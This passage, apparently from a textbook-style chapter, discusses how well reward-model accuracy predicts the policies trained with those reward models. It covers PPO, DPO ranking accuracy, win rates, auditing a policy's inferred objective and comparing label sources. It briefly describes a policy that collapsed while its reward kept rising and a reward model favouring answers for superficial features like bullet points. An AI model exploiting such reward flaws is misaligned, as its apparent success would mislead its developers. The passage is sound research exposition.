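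The last group had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but its policies barely improved on the starting point. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy coming from different model families. Both families start from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, but were trained differently afterward.

The cleanest comparison is between one Llama-based reward model and two from the policy's family, all trained on the same preference data with the same learning rate and number of passes. The Llama-based model scored 69.5 on the benchmark, while the other two scored 60.0 and 58.9. But the policy trained with the Llama-based model reached only 56.4, while the policies trained with the other two reached 59.5 and 60.3. Changing the network under the reward model therefore had about three times the effect of all the variation within the first group.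 The reason is unclear. Reward models slightly favor text from their own family, which might pull the policy toward a style it can't produce well, but no experiment tested this. The experiments used only three Llama-based models and one starting policy, so the size of the effect elsewhere is also unknown.

### Small samples of reward models

Two benchmarks from 2026 also compare accuracy with the results of training. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs responses that are both of good general quality, but only one meets the needs of a particular user. The researchers trained a small policy with each of six reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-n. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best policy.

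Ma and colleagues present these figures as a success because two older benchmarks of personal preferences did worse, at 0.14 or below. But with six reward models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The confidence intervals show that each accuracy is precise, but the correlation is still computed from only six models. Ma and colleagues also trained the policies without a KL penalty, and two of the six ended up worse than the starting model, so the ranking of policies may mostly reflect which runs went wrong.

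*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, such as 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

A reward model can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. For example, when a user says they gave a bad presentation, it might correctly prefer a sympathetic answer, but only because the answer has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues had a stronger language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write reference reasons and check whether each reward model's reasons matched them. Among correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, the reasons failed to match 40% of the time for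 Qwen3-14B and 59% for RRM-32B.

A stricter measure counts a verdict as correct only if its reasons match too. On HelpSteer3, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with policy performance, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. The other two benchmarks gave similar results.

Most of this contrast comes from one of the seven reward models compared, RRM-32B, which had average accuracy but produced a collapsed policy. Among the other six, the published scores give a correlation with policy performance of 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. In a counterexample among these six, training Qwen3-14B further to give correct verdicts lowered its score on the stricter measure from 44.5% to 40.1% but slightly improved the resulting policy, from 59.1 to 59.4.

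Checking reasons still looks worthwhile, because it revealed a failure that accuracy didn't show at all. Rewarding correct reasons during the reward model's training also led to better policies, with a score of 61.7 for the larger model. But the data don't support a general claim that accuracy is nearly useless. Wen and colleagues studied 90 pairs of reward models and found correlations between those two extremes.

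### Why DPO policies can misrank the labelled pairs

DPO trains a policy directly on preference labels, so one way to test the policy is to measure its ranking accuracy, the share of labeled pairs in which it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that ranking accuracy is usually below 60%. On one dataset, four public models trained on preferences scored between 40% and 42%, or 53–54% after a correction for length.

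Part of the explanation is the reference policy, which can favor the worse response so strongly that even successful DPO training leaves the pair misranked. Chen and colleagues work out how far training must go to correct a pair. Let c be the logarithm of the ratio by which the reference policy favors the worse response. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss on that pair is at most

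$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, if the reference policy favors the worse response by a factor of ten, the loss has to fall to 0.58 before the trained policy favors the better one. If c, the natural log of that factor, is 20, the loss has to fall to 0.13, and if c is 50, to 0.007. Values of c this large are common because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer response may be many orders of magnitude less likely than a shorter one.

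In their training runs, DPO corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time held-out loss was lowest. Most of the decrease in loss came from widening the margin on pairs that the reference policy already ranked correctly.

The win rate can rise meanwhile because it depends on the responses the policy actually writes. The two labelled responses to a prompt might each have a probability of one in a trillion, so the policy will practically never write either. Training affects the win rate by also shifting probability among the responses the policy does write. Making clear answers ten times more likely relative to confused ones can improve those responses a great deal without reversing the order of many labelled pairs.

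Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the policy had moved far from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling, so it could not be used to detect the drop in win rate. A developer who chose the version with the best ranking accuracy would have passed over one with a higher win rate.

### What a win rate leaves out

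Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that win rate is the only kind of evaluation that follows from preference data alone. They require two things of an evaluation. If two policies each give a single fixed response to a single prompt, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. And every prompt and response must count in proportion to how often it occurs. The only measures that satisfy both have the form

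$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the opponent and h is any increasing function. With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy fails the second requirement because it gives weight to responses that the policy may never write.

The proof is a good argument against judging a policy by its accuracy on fixed pairs, but it doesn't show that win rate is enough. This is because the second requirement makes the score an average over single responses, which by definition excludes any measure of how varied the responses are or how bad the worst ones are.

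### Reading an objective back from a policy

Scores leave out much about a policy. Inferring each policy's objective from its behavior runs into the same ambiguity as learning a reward from labels, because many objectives fit the same behavior.

We can infer the rewards behind the KL-penalized policy trained on Mira's labels from how often it gives each response, if we also know the reference policy and β. If the reference policy gave all four responses equal probability and β was 1, the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, up to an added constant. If we don't know β, we don't know the scale of the rewards either. And if the reference policy already gave each response as often as the trained policy does, the same behavior fits a reward that treats all four as equally good.

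*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) therefore keeps a probability distribution over possible objectives instead of settling on one. It uses Bayesian inference to raise the probability of objectives that make the observed responses likely and lower the probability of the rest. The audit adds evidence in rounds, and each round should narrow the distribution. If the remaining objectives still disagree on a prompt, that is a sign that the inferred objective isn't reliable there. In a test on a language model trained to be less toxic, training with the inferred objective reduced toxicity about as much as training with the original reward.

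The four responses show how such a distribution narrows. An auditor who knows the reference policy and β might start out thinking it equally likely that a policy was trained on Mira's labels or Tom's. Seeing the policy answer A or C doesn't change those odds, since both policies give those answers equally often. Each B multiplies the odds in favor of Mira by about 7.4, and each D divides them by the same factor. An auditor who looked only at prompts where the policy always answers A would never learn which labels it was trained on.

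A narrow distribution can still be wrong. If the auditor assumes the wrong reference policy, or if the true objective isn't among the candidates, more evidence will narrow the distribution around the wrong answer that fits best.

### A procedure for comparing two label sources

A developer can combine these measures, since no single number covers all of this. First, both sources label the same pairs of responses, sampled from the starting policy. Each source labels some pairs twice to show how often it changes its answer. The disagreements then fall into three groups.

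| Kind of disagreement | How to recognize it | Likely effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | One source reports a tie and the other picks a side | Small with a KL penalty, but GRPO can magnify it |
| Close pair | Both pick a side, but often change their answer when asked again | Mostly averages out |
| Reversal | Each repeats its own answer, and the answers are opposite | Can change the policy, especially if the pair includes a top response |

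Suppose two sources disagree on 300 of 1,000 pairs, of which 270 are ties or close pairs and 30 are scattered reversals. Two other sources disagree on only 150 pairs, but all 150 are reversals in which the same source prefers the longer response. The second two sources have higher label agreement, but training on their labels is much more likely to produce different policies. The reversals are therefore worth checking for a common feature, such as length, tone or a willingness to refuse.

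Next, the developer trains on each set of labels separately and keeps everything else the same, including the network under the reward model, which mattered a lot in the PPO experiments. Each source needs several training runs with different random seeds, as Zhang and Ranganath also recommend, and so does the shuffled-label control. If policies from different sources differ no more than policies from repeated runs on the same source, the disagreement had no visible effect.

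Estimating a win rate precisely takes many comparisons. With 2,500 judgments, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, which accounts only for random variation in the prompts and the judging. Comparing the two policies directly is more informative than comparing each with a baseline, since they may beat the baseline on different prompts.

The developer should then compare the responses themselves. Drawing many responses to each prompt shows differences in length, refusals, lists and variety that an average score hides. A language model can also compute the probability of any response, so it is possible to estimate the KL divergence between two policies by averaging

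$$\log \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_2(y \mid x)}$$

over responses from the first. For the policies trained on Mira's and Tom's labels, this is 0.41, although both answer A equally often. Again, the number to compare it with is the divergence between two runs on the same labels.

Finally, the developer should repeat the comparison under changed conditions: unfamiliar prompts, longer conversations, a weaker KL penalty, or prompts that rule out the usual best answer. Omar and Ines wanted the same action until the odds changed. Similarly, the policies from two label sources may match only on the prompts used in training. If an earlier step revealed consistent reversals, the new prompts should include cases where those reversals would decide the answer.
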